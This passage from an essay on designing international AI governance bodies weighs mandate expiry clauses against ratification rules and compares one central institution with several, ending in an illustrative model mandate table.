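Organisations tend to acquire new tasks, often because their members want them to. The Financial Action Task Force began with the laundering of drug money. Its members added terrorist financing in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It had a fixed-term mandate that ministers renewed several times before making it open-ended in 2019. The expiry dates did not stop the organisation from expanding, but ministers had to review it every few years and approve its current role.

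The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which governments founded to help formerly communist countries build market economies, followed a stricter procedure. To lend in Egypt and Morocco after the Arab uprisings of 2011, it needed every member to accept an amendment to its purpose. It still expanded, and later did so again into sub-Saharan Africa, but no government could claim that this had happened without its knowledge.

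American officials worry that a UN forum for dialogue will drift into governance, and a rule like the bank's would address most of that worry. But the rule shouldn't apply to every change, because new problems can fall outside an existing mandate, as SARS fell outside the old health regulations. If an AI body needed approval from 190 parliaments before it could collect reports on a new kind of incident, its reporting would always lag behind events. Founders can let members update the details of an existing task by vote and require ratification for any new power over states or companies.

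An expiry clause can also let a single state close a body before its work is done. A panel of UN experts reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea, under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed a month later while the sanctions stayed in force. A body with no expiry date can outlive its purpose. The UN's Trusteeship Council still formally exists, although it finished its work in 1994, when the last territory it supervised became independent.

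Governments took a more sensible approach with the 2010 cocoa agreement, which ran for ten years with limited extensions. A UN conference adopted its replacement in February 2026, as UNCTAD's *2026 年国际可可协定* (2026) records. For AI, whether a mandate expires by default could depend on the task. Routine work such as incident reporting would continue unless members voted to stop it, so no single state could end it with a veto. Intrusive powers such as inspection would lapse unless members renewed them.

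### One organisation or several?

All these choices are harder if one organisation does everything, because a universal forum and an inspectorate need different members, voting rules and budgets. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) compares a central body with several separate ones, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. A central body has more political weight, and small countries can follow its work without sending people to many separate meetings.

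It also makes "forum shopping" harder, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer it wants. In the 1980s, developing countries were resisting stronger patent protection at the UN's intellectual property agency, so the United States and other rich countries moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they had more to bargain with. The resulting 1994 agreement bound every member of the new WTO.

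Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a central body would be slow to set up and slow to adapt, and would have to choose between many members with light duties and few members with heavy ones. They concluded that a well-designed central body could work better than a fragmented system, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

Later writers have mostly favoured several bodies, partly because they see no prospect of a single one. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expect a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Huw Roberts and colleagues argue in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that rivalry between states and the poor condition of existing institutions rule out an ambitious new body. They would strengthen the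 existing institutions and coordinate them better.

Events since then lend some support to both sides. The United States voted against the UN Scientific Panel but has stayed in the network of testing institutes. If one organisation had done both jobs, the world might have lost both because of the American objection. Yet in 2026 a country that wanted to follow AI diplomacy had to send people to New Delhi in February, to Geneva and then Shanghai within two weeks in July, and to Bridgetown in November. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot do that properly. Governments can also now choose whichever suits them best among a Chinese organisation that promises few constraints, an American export programme and the UN.

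The harm from having several bodies do the same work depends on the work. A second scientific assessment is a useful check on the first, but a second incident desk is a nuisance because a report may reach only one of them. A rival body with a looser cap on training runs would defeat the purpose of the cap, since developers could move to its member countries. The argument for a single institution is therefore strongest for functions such as training caps, which governments are furthest from agreeing on, so several bodies make more sense for now.

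Separate bodies would still need to understand one another. Graylin describes a proposal from a session in Shanghai for "interfaces" between national systems instead of a common rulebook: shared terms for incidents, a common reporting form, and recognition of each other's tests. The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances while remaining enemies. WAICO and the testing network could adopt the same incident form without either joining the other.

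### A model mandate

The illustrative mandate below has no legal standing. It is for a modest body that any state or separately governed economy may join. "Both groups" means the states that host frontier developers and all other members, with each group deciding by a two-thirds vote.

| Status | What the mandate says | The design choice that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The body shall | Hold one open meeting a year and publish where governments disagree | Universal membership, and a chairs' summary that needs no government's approval |
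| The body shall | Publish a yearly scientific assessment that no government may edit | Experts who serve as individuals, and permanent staff who take no instructions |
| The body shall | Keep common test methods up to date | A technical committee that decides by two-thirds, with seconded experts who may not assess their own employer or country |
| The body shall | Pass on incident notices within 24 hours to members that file their own | Dues, with a 10 per cent ceiling on any member's share, and no expiry date |
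| The body shall | Run a pool of donated computing power for countries that cannot buy it | A separate fund for gifts, with no votes or posts attached |
| Only after a further treaty | Inspect data centres | Ratification by each state that admits inspectors |
| Only after a further treaty | Check compliance with a limit on large training runs | Approval by both groups, and expiry after five years unless both renew it |
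| The body may not | Decide how many commercial chips a country or company receives | An amendment rule that requires every member to ratify any change to this line |
| The body may not | Choose the leaders or the research programme of any laboratory | The same amendment rule, and a ban on accepting gifts for this purpose |
| The body may not | Impose penalties | Staff who report breaches to the members, which then act under their own laws |
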